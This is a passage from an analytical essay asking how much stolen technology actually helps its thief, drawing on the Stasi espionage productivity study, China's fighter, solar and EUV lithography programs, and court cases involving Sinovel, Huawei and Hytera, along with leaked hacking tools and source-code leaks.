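Fuchs's information may have saved the Soviet Union time even though its project took as long as the American one. The country was recovering from a devastating war and had to find its own uranium and build its own reactors, so the project might have taken longer without the information. It is also unclear whether a lack of tacit knowledge caused most of the delay. British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and came home with much of the experience that the Soviet designers lacked, yet Britain did not test its first bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Britain started later and spent less, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that money and industrial effort mattered at least as much as having the right people.

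Dennis's other examples are also mixed. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 and gave it access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. But Livermore was deliberately trying something different from Los Alamos, so its failures are poor evidence of how hard copying is. Pakistan is a closer parallel to theft. According to press reports that Dennis cites with caution, China gave it a bomb design and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982, but Pakistan's own work seems to have gone hardly any faster.

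MacKenzie and Spinardi give reasons not to exaggerate how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds a country back. Earlier programs show newcomers how hard the task is, civilian nuclear power teaches some of the same skills, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb. Dennis thinks that this lack is unlikely to stop a weapons program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. On this view, a stolen design saves a country some of the work, but the country's inexperience still slows the rest.

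### What East Germany gained from its spies

These cases do not show how much time or money the thief saved by stealing. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates something like this for a whole economy. It measures how spying affected East German industry, using an electronic catalog kept by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The catalog lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989, each with keywords and the date it arrived.

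Their method is easiest to follow in the working paper, where Glitz and Meyersson (2017) assigned 151,627 of the items to 16 industries by their keywords. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from given amounts of labor and capital, in both East and West Germany. They defined the gap between the two as the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. Their main estimate, in simplified form, is

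change in gap over three years = −0.049 × S + other influences

where S is the number of stolen items that the industry received in the previous three years for each million euros of its output. The other influences include patenting in both countries, the size of the gap at the start, and anything that affected all industries in a given year. S typically varied by about 1.4 (one standard deviation), and an increase of that size went with a fall of about 7% in West Germany's productivity relative to East Germany's.

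This might happen even if the spying didn't help, for instance if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the differences in S that came from where informants already were in 1970, and then using only those that came from productive informants falling silent, often perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both versions gave larger effects. They also checked the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen information. Taken together, these gaps showed no clear relationship with it. The evidence is good for such a secretive subject, but it comes from only 16 industries in a planned economy, where productivity is hard to measure.

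The published article concludes that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and gives the total returns as roughly 10 billion euros a year. By the working paper's measure, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989. A ratio 13.3% lower would be about 30%, so the spying was valuable but still left East Germany far behind.

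Much of what the Stasi collected was probably of no use. Its evaluators gave the rating "very valuable" to only 2.8% of the items they graded, and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. The great majority were rated average or valuable and had no detectable effect. Items rated as low value also seemed to help, which suggests the grades or the estimates are unreliable. Lindsay was right to expect that a large haul would contain a lot of waste, but the East German case shows that a few good items can make the whole haul worthwhile.

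The Stasi was also good at getting information to the people who could use it, and companies could order what they wanted. In November 1986, for example, the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, which had a Stasi branch office on its premises, requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology and a sample in 1988. East Germany had other advantages that few thieves share. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that it shared a language with West Germany and had a similar economy, which made West German technology easier for it to absorb than American technology was for the Soviet Union. Most of the informants were engineers, scientists or other employees, who could judge what was worth taking better than an outsider could. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*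 notes that Western trade embargoes and changes in how spies work may limit how far the result applies today. Hackers can copy far more than the Stasi's informants could carry, but they may know less about what they are copying.

Spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research, as Lindsay and Cheung's warning about relying on espionage suggests. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper's simulations, the lost research canceled about a quarter of the productivity gain from spying.

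The most useful result for judging the skeptics is that the East German industries closest to West German productivity gained the most from stolen technology. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups, from the smallest productivity gap between East and West Germany in the same industry to the largest. In the first group, the effect of an additional stolen item per million euros of output was about six times as large as in the third group and twelve times as large as in the fourth, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. If absorptive capacity did not matter, one would expect the most backward industries to gain at least as much from each item, since they had the most to learn, whereas Cohen and Levinthal's model predicts that they would gain less.

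The skeptics seem to be right that a thief needs absorptive capacity. But to conclude that theft yields little, they must also assume that the thief has little of it, which was false for a good part of East German industry. This implies that a country's spies become more useful as its engineers improve, at least until there is little left to steal. Evidence that China struggled with stolen designs when its industry was weak may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do with them later.

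However, an industry could come close to West German productivity without using advanced technology. East Germany at times matched the West in food and tobacco, oil refining and utilities, where the technology is mature and may therefore be easier to absorb, whatever the thief already knows. The study cannot fully separate the effect of mature technology from that of existing knowledge. Electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, was among those where East Germany was furthest behind, and the gap widened despite more than 100,000 stolen items. According to estimates in the working paper, West German productivity in electronics was 416% higher than East Germany's in 1989 and would have been 562% higher without the spying. But this calculation applies the average effect across all industries to each stolen item. Stolen items helped less where the gap was wide, so electronics probably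 gained less than these figures imply.

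## Did the skeptical view hold up after 2015?

Lindsay and the Gillis doubted that stolen data would help China much with products as sophisticated as fighter aircraft. Chinese engineers have improved a great deal since then. If East Germany is any guide, that should have made China's spies more useful. China's record since 2015 is therefore a harder test of the skeptical view than the evidence available when they wrote.

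### Fighters and their engines

When the J-20 first appeared at its factory in Chengdu in late 2010, some Western observers thought it was a technology demonstrator at best, according to Newdick's *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (2026). In 2020 China had about 50 J-20s and was making about 20 a year. By late 2025 it had about 300 in service and was making about 120 a year, according to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a survey from the British defense think tank RUSI. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s, though it also flies several hundred of the newer F-35.

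These figures are outsiders' estimates and are hard to reconcile. FlightGlobal (2026) reports an analyst's lower estimate, based on satellite images, of up to 100 aircraft a year. The aviation specialist Andreas Rupprecht spotted what seemed to be the 300th J-20 in the fall of 2025, and told Newdick that China had probably received around 500 by mid-2026. That would mean about 200 aircraft in less than a year, more than either estimated production rate. Even at the lower rate, China would build more J-20s in two years than the US Air Force has F-22s.

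The Gillis doubted that the J-20 was as good as the F-22, and a high production rate does not show that it is, because a factory can build a hundred aircraft a year with screw heads that stick out. RUSI describes the J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature and the current version as technologically mature, but nobody outside China has published measurements of how well the aircraft evades radar. The dates also fit the Gillis' narrower conclusion that copying is no longer a quick way to catch up. If the J-20 matured in about 2025, it did so twenty years after the F-22 entered service.

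China's progress is clearer with engines, which Brenner and the Gillis had both singled out as a weakness. Newdick reports that the J-20 now comes with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025), a Strategist commentary on a military parade in Beijing, notes that the Y-20B transport plane flew there with China's first domestic high-bypass engine, the fuel-efficient kind that airliners use. China did this with hardly any civil engine industry, whereas Western military engines rely on suppliers that the airline business supports.

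On December 26, 2024, footage appeared of two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft. Erickson (2024), in *The J-36 and Shenyang Stealth Fighters*, calls the layout of the larger, three-engine aircraft unprecedented. RUSI thinks both are almost certainly still prototypes. They show that China is no longer just trying to reproduce aircraft that America already flies, but they provide little evidence about theft. Stolen data on radar-absorbing coatings, for instance, would not be visible in a photograph. A close resemblance would not prove theft either, since designers who want to evade the same radars may arrive at similar shapes.

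The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) suggests that accumulated engineering experience explains the new aircraft better than copying or sudden genius does. An engineer who joined the Chengdu company in the late 1990s could have worked on four new combat aircraft in succession, as well as on major upgrades, while an American counterpart might have worked on one from start to finish. Some of China's projects were copies, and the KJ-600 radar plane follows an American design so closely that it lacks a moving rudder on the same inner tail fin. But even copying gave engineers practice. This is Cohen and Levinthal's mechanism operating over a generation. The skeptics mostly asked whether a given theft would produce a given product, and paid less attention to this mechanism.

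A June 2026 US Air Force analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe gives the skeptics more support. In Military Times' summary, China has learned "the wrong lessons" from American stealth. Ecklebe argues that Chinese experts regard stealth as a matter of advanced hardware, whereas American success has come from combining the hardware with tactics. In his account, China replicated features of the F-35 in its newer J-35 but neglected adaptable software and new tactics. He also says that unreliable engines limit how often the J-20 can fly. If this is right, China has absorbed what drawings and photographs can convey but missed much of what American crews learn through practice, as Polanyi might have expected.

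The analysis relies heavily on Chinese media and military journals, however, and Chinese planners may know more than they publish. Ecklebe also considers China's air defenses formidable because they integrate data from many sensors, a strength one would not expect from a military that cares too much about individual pieces of equipment. At the Beijing parade, tankers and radar planes led most of the fighter formations, and The Strategist took this as a sign that China treats air power as an integrated whole. Chinese training has also become more realistic, according to RUSI, partly because experienced former Western aircrew have been teaching Chinese pilots. China hired them for experience it could not have gained by hacking.

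### Solar panels

China has done far better in solar power. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's manufacturing at every key stage of solar panel production. Solar was also one of Brenner's counterexamples, so at first it looks like the best case against the skeptics.

The SolarWorld theft is weaker evidence that stolen technology can be put to use, because Chinese companies already led the solar industry when it happened. According to the 2014 indictment that Brenner cited, Chinese military hackers broke into SolarWorld, a German-owned company with a factory in Oregon, in 2012. China was by then the world's largest maker of solar panels, and that same year the US Commerce Department found that Chinese companies were selling panels in America at unfairly low prices. The hackers took information about SolarWorld's costs and production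 line, and its lawyers' correspondence about the trade dispute. These files may have helped Chinese companies keep their lead or fight the trade case.

Earlier undetected thefts could have contributed to China's success in solar panels, but there are well-documented alternative explanations. Shi Zhengrong, who founded Suntech, one of the first big Chinese panel makers, had trained with a leading solar research group in Australia, and Chinese companies bought much of their early production equipment from Western suppliers. Solar panels are also simpler than fighter jets, with fewer parts and less demanding operating conditions. China's success with them refutes a blanket prediction that it would stay behind, but not Lindsay's prediction, which was about the most sophisticated products.

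### Printing chips

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines that chip factories can use. A laser produces the light by hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second and heating it to about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

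China has tried hard to get this technology. The AI Futures Project reports that it has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and in 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. Yet China's prototype machine had not made a working chip by August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

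In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Commercial machines need about 250 watts or more. The company promises a commercial product within three to five years, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine around such a source within a decade. One expert suggested that the announcements were partly meant to persuade America and its allies that export controls were pointless.

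The Shenzhen project got as far as it did because of its people. Its team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology. The project also bought parts of older ASML machines secondhand. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk, and workers who succeeded received a bonus. This amounts to a deliberate program for acquiring tacit knowledge, and it is hard to see why China would need one if the hacked files had been enough.

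Still, difficulty in absorbing technology may not be the whole reason for the delay. Chinese companies have done much better with other chipmaking tools, such as those that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in these two categories, though this is a weak comparison because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. The Gillis could reasonably reply that lithography machines are more complex. But Chinese chipmakers also had little reason to put up with poor domestic lithography while they could buy ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they even made their 7-nanometer chips on stockpiled machines of this kind. Like Collins's laboratory that bought its laser, they had the finished machine without being able to build one.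 Because their customers preferred the foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers probably had few chances to improve their own in a working factory.

That is beginning to change. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that China planned to make five of the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. A researcher whom Sterling quotes blames American export controls for creating a market for the Chinese machines. If she is right, some of the earlier gap was due to a lack of demand rather than a failure to understand foreign technology.

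### Why progress is weak evidence about theft

Nobody can observe what China would have achieved without stealing technology, and it had many other sources of progress. According to official Chinese statistics, the country's spending on research and development rose from about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2015 to 3.6 trillion in 2024. Over the same years, Chinese scientists returned from abroad, foreign companies shared technology with Chinese partners, and the government subsidized favored industries. Any of these could have produced progress that outsiders might attribute to espionage. FDD, a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, told a Senate committee that much of China's technology acquisition is "entirely licit" (FDD, 2025).

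Some cases would be hard to classify even with all the facts. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, now leads a team at a Chinese state institute. The team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters does not accuse Lin of taking any files. Lin's expertise came partly from ASML, but the patents may still be original work, so the case could be called either technology transfer or domestic research.

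A lasting gap is equally weak evidence that theft was useless. China might be behind ASML today and still be years ahead of where it would have been without theft. The AI Futures Project's forecast gives a rough way to estimate this, because it starts from the assumption that China will take about as long as ASML did. The global industry took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, to go from starting commercial EUV development to large-scale production. If serious Chinese work began in 2015 or 2021, the same interval would put China's large-scale production in 2038 or 2044. The forecasters also judge the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to machines that ASML had in 2006 or 2008, 14 or 12 years before large-scale production, which would put China's in 2039 or 2037.

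By the same dates, the pioneers needed nine to eleven years to reach the stage that China reached in four to ten. This suggests that China had a head start, although its size depends almost entirely on when China is thought to have begun. The head start need not have come from theft. China knew from published research that tin worked better than xenon as the light source, which ASML had to find out for itself, and it had also hired staff and obtained secondhand parts. If China reaches large-scale production well before 2037, something will have saved it time, but the date alone won't show what it was.

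Better evidence would tie a particular theft to a particular result. If investigators could show that a design team changed course soon after receiving a stolen file, or that a product repeated an obscure mistake in the original, they would have reason to think the file contributed. The KJ-600's rudder is weak evidence because anyone can see that feature in photographs. It would also help to know whether Chinese design institutes order particular documents, as Carl Zeiss Jena did. If they still do so after years of receiving stolen material, they presumably find it useful.

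For whole industries, researchers would ideally repeat Glitz and Meyersson's study of East Germany using a Chinese equivalent of the Stasi's catalog. They are unlikely to get one, since the Stasi's became available only because East Germany collapsed. It would be more practical to compare Chinese companies after successful thefts with similar companies after failed ones, as Kao and Tadepalli did for the American victims. This comparison would miss undiscovered thefts, which may be the most successful.

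### Theft or investment?

Some American officials and former officials are much more confident than this evidence justifies. In June 2026 the former intelligence official David Shedd told a House committee that a campaign of stealing technology was a "much more credible" explanation of China's economic rise than state planning or its position as the center of world manufacturing. Shedd (2026) pointed out that China's economy grew from $1.3 trillion in 2001 to nearly $21 trillion in 2025. But those totals cover the whole economy, including housing and restaurants, so theft could matter a great deal in a few advanced industries and still account for very little of the growth.

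The USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter from a commission that advises Congress on China, gives most of the credit to planning, "massive state funding" and a willingness to change policies that were not working. This explanation fits solar power better than lithography, which China has prioritized for nearly twenty years while still lagging in EUV. CSIS mentions an announced investment of $43 billion in EUV and compares China's research funding to "throwing money against the wall to see what sticks". If the EUV gap counts against theft, it should count against subsidies too, but it more probably shows that neither money nor stolen files can quickly replace a network of experienced suppliers.

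In a third account, published by the US National Defense University in 2025, espionage and innovation reinforce each other. Cohen and Levinthal's model shows how this could work. Suppose a country's own research is worth 100 units, and it steals knowledge worth another 100 but can use only a fifth of it. It then has 120 units, 20 of them from theft. Later its own research is worth 300 units, and because its engineers have improved, it can use two fifths of another 100 stolen units. It now has 340 units, 40 of them from theft. Theft now yields twice as much usable knowledge, but its share of the total has fallen from 17% to 12%.

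In this example, those who warn that Chinese espionage is becoming more valuable and those who credit China's own investment are both right. The credit cannot be fully divided between theft and investment, because 20 of the 40 stolen units are usable only thanks to the additional research. The example leaves out two opposing effects. Engineers who study stolen designs may do better research afterwards, but stolen technology can also displace research, as Glitz and Meyersson found in East Germany. It is unknown which effect is stronger in China. I would not expect displacement to dominate in a country whose research spending has more than doubled in nine years, but that is a guess from total spending, and particular companies may well have cut back.

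### How the skeptics' claims fared

Neither Lindsay nor the Gillis appears to have withdrawn their arguments. The Gillis have little need to, since China's two decades of work on the J-20 and its engines are consistent with their view that it could not catch up cheaply or quickly. By 2019, Lindsay's coauthor Cheung had shifted his emphasis toward China's growing ability to absorb foreign technology.

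The prediction that China would stay behind has fared worst. It was wrong about solar panels and now looks doubtful for combat aircraft, the example Lindsay chose. It has held up in EUV lithography, where even insiders on the Chinese project do not expect working chips before about 2030.

The skeptics were right that stolen data is hard to use without experienced people, and the Shenzhen laboratory is strong evidence for this. But they underestimated how far China could get around the problem by hiring those people. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese economic espionage, which makes sense if an insider can explain the files as well as copy them. The claim that hacking alone yields little remains untested, because nobody has measured what China's projects would have cost without it.

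Nobody has publicly tested the claim about the volume of data either. The USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities*, from 2022, describes an "astounding improvement" in Chinese hackers' abilities since 2013. Skilled hackers may choose their targets better and steal less useless data. But the commission's evidence is mostly about breaking into networks, which is a different skill from getting the right file to the right engineer.

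## When has stolen source code worked almost at once?

Software should be among the easiest things to steal and use. Programmers write it as source code, which people can read and edit, and a program called a compiler translates that code into instructions for a chip. Compiling takes minutes or hours, and anyone can get a compiler.

Software theft also leaves better evidence than the theft of an aircraft design. Investigators can compare two programs line by line and look for mistakes that appear in both. Several such cases have reached American courts.

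### Sinovel's wind turbines

The most detailed record concerns Sinovel, a Beijing company that was one of the world's largest makers of wind turbines. Sinovel built the turbines but bought their electrical controls from American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company that had been a supplier since 2006, according to a Sinovel manager (Interfax, 2011). The main controls were a computer at the base of the tower and a power module at the top, which exchanged signals within milliseconds to turn the blades' rotation into electricity for the grid.

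Sinovel particularly needed AMSC's software for "low voltage ride-through". When the voltage on a grid dips briefly, a turbine without this feature may shut down, and if a whole wind farm shuts down at once, the dip can become a blackout. China's main grid company began requiring the feature in 2009, so Sinovel needed it for its new turbines and for thousands already in the field. Buying it was expensive. By March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy over $700 million in further products and services, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft*.

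Sinovel seems to have tried first without inside help. In 2010, engineers from AMSC's Austrian subsidiary were servicing Sinovel turbines in the Gobi Desert when they found one running altered software. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent in charge of the case, said on the Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection's podcast *Brand Protection Stories* (2021) that AMSC suspected Sinovel but did not want to offend its largest customer. AMSC kept doing business with Sinovel, but encrypted the software and added a timer that would shut it off if Sinovel stopped paying.

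Sinovel then recruited Dejan Karabasevic, a discontented engineer who headed the automation department at the Austrian subsidiary. Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* quotes the main dates from the indictment. On February 26, 2011, a Sinovel technology manager, Zhao Haichun, offered Karabasevic a contract worth about $1.7 million over six years, roughly double his pay. On March 7 Karabasevic copied the power module's source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin. On June 2 Zhao wrote to him from a wind farm in Gansu province that he had successfully tested the new software on 21 turbines by simulating a dip in voltage, and he credited Karabasevic with the success.

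That was 87 days after the theft, and Karabasevic had spent much of the time making the code work. Sinovel had put him up in a Beijing apartment with a test bench that reproduced the turbine's two main pieces of control hardware. When Su Liying, the deputy director of Sinovel's research department, complained of error messages from the stolen code, Karabasevic modified it to run more smoothly, according to Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets*. Either Sinovel's own engineers could not fix the errors or they found it easier to ask him. Sinovel would not have had this help if a hacker had sent it the same files.

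Sinovel's two attempts are a rough test of how much the source code and an insider helped. On the first attempt it had neither, but it managed to alter AMSC's software, and AMSC responded with encryption. On the second it had both, and within three months it had software that it could install across a wind farm. Because it gained the code and the engineer together, nobody can say how far it would have got with the code alone. The 87 days also leave out the planning, which according to Mayers began in the fall of 2010.

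Sinovel already had the hardware, which probably mattered just as much. AMSC had written the software for controls that Sinovel had been installing in its own turbines for years, so Sinovel had no new machine to build. The source code also gave Sinovel more freedom than a copy of the finished program would have, because a finished program is much harder to adapt to another company's parts. AMSC (2011) believed that Sinovel had used the stolen material to upgrade turbines already in the field, and potentially to let them run on core electrical parts from other manufacturers.

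AMSC later accused Sinovel in Chinese courts of putting the stolen code into more than 1,000 turbines. In October 2011, Sinovel copied the code into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts. FBI agents climbed four Massachusetts turbines under the pretext of a grid inspection and copied the software inside. That software matched the version Karabasevic had modified in Beijing.

Karabasevic pleaded guilty in Austria. In the American case, Sinovel argued that there was no evidence he had taken the code without authorization and that AMSC had not protected it adequately, according to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). A Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018 of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, but the largest fine it could impose was $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million,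 about a tenth of those losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft*.

It is harder to say what Sinovel gained. Much of AMSC's loss came from losing its biggest customer, and Sinovel still had to buy electrical parts from somebody. Sinovel told Interfax that it had stopped taking AMSC's shipments because the products did not meet the grid's requirements, which may be why it wanted the ride-through code so badly. By 2013, falling prices and global competition had badly hurt Sinovel, and Chinese regulators were investigating it. Sinovel had put the stolen code to use within months, but working software was not enough to keep it ahead in the turbine market.

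### Cisco's code in Huawei's routers

In January 2003 the American company Cisco sued its Chinese rival Huawei. Both make routers, which direct traffic between computer networks. Cisco (2003) alleged that Huawei's operating system contained parts of Cisco's, including identical file names and bugs. Huawei soon admitted some copying. It said that an outsider gave one of its employees a disk of router source code in June 1999, and that in July some of that code reached an engineer who was writing Huawei's version of EIGRP, Cisco's method for routers to find the best path for data.

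Cisco disputed this account, and Judge Ward (2003), in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Huawei Technologies, Co., Ltd*, did not decide how Huawei got the code. If Huawei's account is true, the code took a month to get from a stranger's disk to the engineer who could use it. The file only had to move between colleagues, whereas the skeptics thought stolen files would get lost between Chinese institutions. The court's opinion does not say when Huawei first sold routers containing the code. Huawei had stopped selling them in America by the end of 2002, so it took at most three and a half years to start selling them, and perhaps far less.

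Huawei had plenty of absorptive capacity. In 2003 it told IT World Canada that 46% of its 22,000 staff, or about 10,000 people, worked in research and development, and it had spent $342 million on R&D in 2001. It may also have wanted help from Cisco's staff. According to Out-Law, Cisco filed court papers to show that Huawei had tried to recruit Cisco engineers for important projects. However, no account of the EIGRP copying depends on help from a Cisco engineer.

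Some of the copied code had little value to Huawei. In June 2004 a neutral expert who had reviewed Huawei's software reported that two more Cisco files had been copied into it. Excerpts that Cisco later published describe a routine for comparing two pieces of text. Huawei's developers had copied it electronically, with its comments and spacing intact. Such routines are standard, and Huawei had three of its own, so the copying can hardly have saved more than a few hours' work. A company with 10,000 people in research can use stolen code at once, but it could also have written much of that code itself.

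EIGRP was more valuable, because it belonged to Cisco and would have helped Huawei's routers work alongside Cisco's. In June 2003 Ward ordered Huawei to stop using the EIGRP code anywhere in the world, and barred engineers who had worked with it from developing a replacement. Huawei said that its new software did not use EIGRP. Haley (2004), in *Cisco Withdraws Suit Against Huawei*, reports that Cisco dropped the case in July 2004 after Huawei had changed its products. A Huawei executive later said that the review had found no infringement and that the disputed code was already available on the internet. Cisco published the excerpts in response.

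Losing the stolen code does not seem to have held Huawei back for long, since it went on to become one of the world's largest makers of network equipment. The case is therefore weak evidence that the code made much difference to Huawei, though it is good evidence that a capable company can put someone else's code into a product.

### Motorola's engineers at Hytera

In 2006 Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, was struggling to develop digital radios as good as Motorola's, which police forces and other public agencies use. Judge Hamilton (2024), in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, describes how the company decided to "leapfrog Motorola" by stealing from it. In 2007 Hytera's chief executive approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, and offered him shares that were later worth about $2.5 million. Kok then helped Hytera hire two of his colleagues,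 who brought source code and more than 10,000 technical documents with them.

Hytera knew what it was looking for. In June 2008 one of the two, Y.T. Kok, was secretly on both companies' payrolls. He downloaded more than a hundred Motorola documents to answer specific requests about problems Hytera hadn't solved in its own radios. Like Carl Zeiss Jena, Hytera could ask for what it needed, so it avoided most of the information overload that Lindsay expected.

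Hytera launched its first radios with the stolen technology in 2010 and added others until 2014. Witnesses at the trial described them as functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's. Minor coding errors in Motorola's software appeared in the same places in Hytera's. This links the product to the theft much more closely than any public evidence does for China's fighter aircraft.

Two years is quick for a company that had been failing for years, though much slower than Sinovel. Hytera had to fit the stolen code into its own software and build a radio around it, and it had engineers from Motorola to help. They presumably knew why the code was written as it was and which documents to trust. The case shows what a competitor can do with both files and experienced people, but it is weak evidence of what Hytera would have done with only the files from a hacker.

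The court records also contain a rare estimate of what a thief saved. The trial judge found that Hytera had avoided $73.6 million in research and development costs and earned about $272 million in profit on the radios between 2010 and June 2019. Both figures are rough. Hytera had fabricated evidence that inflated its own research costs, and it argued that its own work deserved credit for part of the profits. In 2024 the appeals court told the trial court to reconsider that argument for the copyright damages. It expected those damages to fall sharply, mainly because American copyright law did not cover Hytera's foreign sales.

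Hytera pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in January 2025. In March 2026 a judge in Chicago fined it $50 million after finding that it had cost Motorola $214 million in profits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). Motorola Solutions' *Legal Actions Against Hytera* lists a September 2025 ruling that Hytera was still using the stolen secrets, about 17 years after the downloads. Hytera had either never learned to do without them or not thought it worth the effort. Lindsay and Cheung warned of this kind of dependence, though it was profitable for Hytera for a long time.

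### Hacking tools that anyone could download

In the fastest case, attackers put leaked tools to use within a month, without an insider's help. On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts believe came from the NSA. Twenty-eight days later, on May 12, criminals or spies used one of them to spread WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run health services in England. On June 27, 74 days after the leak, NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine, also using the leaked tools. It crippled multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

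The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. Prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and six Russian officers in 2020, but none has stood trial. Nobody has shown that the tools' developers helped either group. Both governments employed experienced hackers, however, so beginners might have taken longer. The hackers also had a reason to hurry, because Microsoft had issued a fix in March and the tools became less useful as people installed it.

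WannaCry's makers did not use their tool especially well. A security researcher stopped most of the worm's spread within hours, and they seem to have collected little more than $100,000 in ransom. Lindsay and Cheung's last step, competitive application, assumes that the thief has to outdo competitors. Sinovel had to sell turbines and Hytera had to sell radios, but an attacker who wants to cause damage only needs the tool to work on enough unprotected machines. A stolen weapon of this kind can therefore do serious damage even if it earns the thief little.

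### Leaks that came to little

Court cases make theft look more successful than it is. AMSC could prove its case because the FBI found AMSC's software running in Sinovel's turbines, and Motorola could claim Hytera's profits because Hytera had made some. If Hytera's engineers had failed to understand the files and given up, Motorola might never have known about the theft. Suppose that ten thefts in every hundred lead to a working product, and that victims discover eight of those ten but only eight of the other ninety. Half of the known thefts would then be successes, even though only one in ten of all thefts succeeded.

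Some thefts in court records failed, but often only because the police intervened before anyone could use the stolen material. Tromblay describes Yu Long, whom American agents arrested in 2014 after he tried to fly to China with documents on the engines of the F-22 and F-35. His case doesn't show whether Chinese engineers would have understood the documents.

Large leaks are a useful check, because people hear about them whether or not anyone uses the code. In January 2023 somebody posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, the Russian internet company, including code for its search engine, maps and taxi service. Marketers studied it for clues to how Yandex ranks websites, but no one is known to have built a rival search engine from it. Much of the code was of little use without Yandex's users, data centers, constantly updated copy of the web and trained models, and of these the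 leak included only a few of the models.

Chinese hackers stole part of Google's source code in the attack Google disclosed in 2010. No product is known to have come from that theft either, although secret use would be hard to spot. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong two months after the disclosure, so its local competitors would have gained customers even without the stolen code.

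In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets its AI models write and edit software on a user's computer. The code ran on an ordinary laptop, and programmers quickly made copies and rewrites, but no major rival is known to have come from it. Claude Code relies on a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, and the leak did not include the model's weights. Programmers could connect the code to other companies' models, but they had less reason to because OpenAI and Google had already published the code of similar programs.

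A secret theft may also achieve more than leaks suggest. Established companies have good reason to avoid code widely known to belong to someone else, because a court might bar their engineers from a whole line of work, as Ward did at Huawei. That risk is lower for a thief whose victim hasn't noticed the theft.

### Conditions for quick use

In the fastest cases, the stolen code was complete enough to do its job, ran on equipment the thief already had, and could be used without understanding how it worked. The leaked hacking tools came closest to meeting all three conditions, and attackers used them within 28 days. Sinovel had the code and the turbines, but the code gave error messages until somebody who understood it fixed the errors, and the first large test came after 87 days. Hytera had to build a product around the code it stole, and needed about two years. The less fully a case met the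 conditions, the longer the delay, but this pattern is only suggestive because a cyberattack, a software upgrade and a new radio differ in many other ways.

Sinovel used the stolen code quickly, but it had hired somebody who understood the code, just as the Shenzhen laboratory hired ASML's engineers. The case is therefore less of an exception to the skeptics' argument than it seems.

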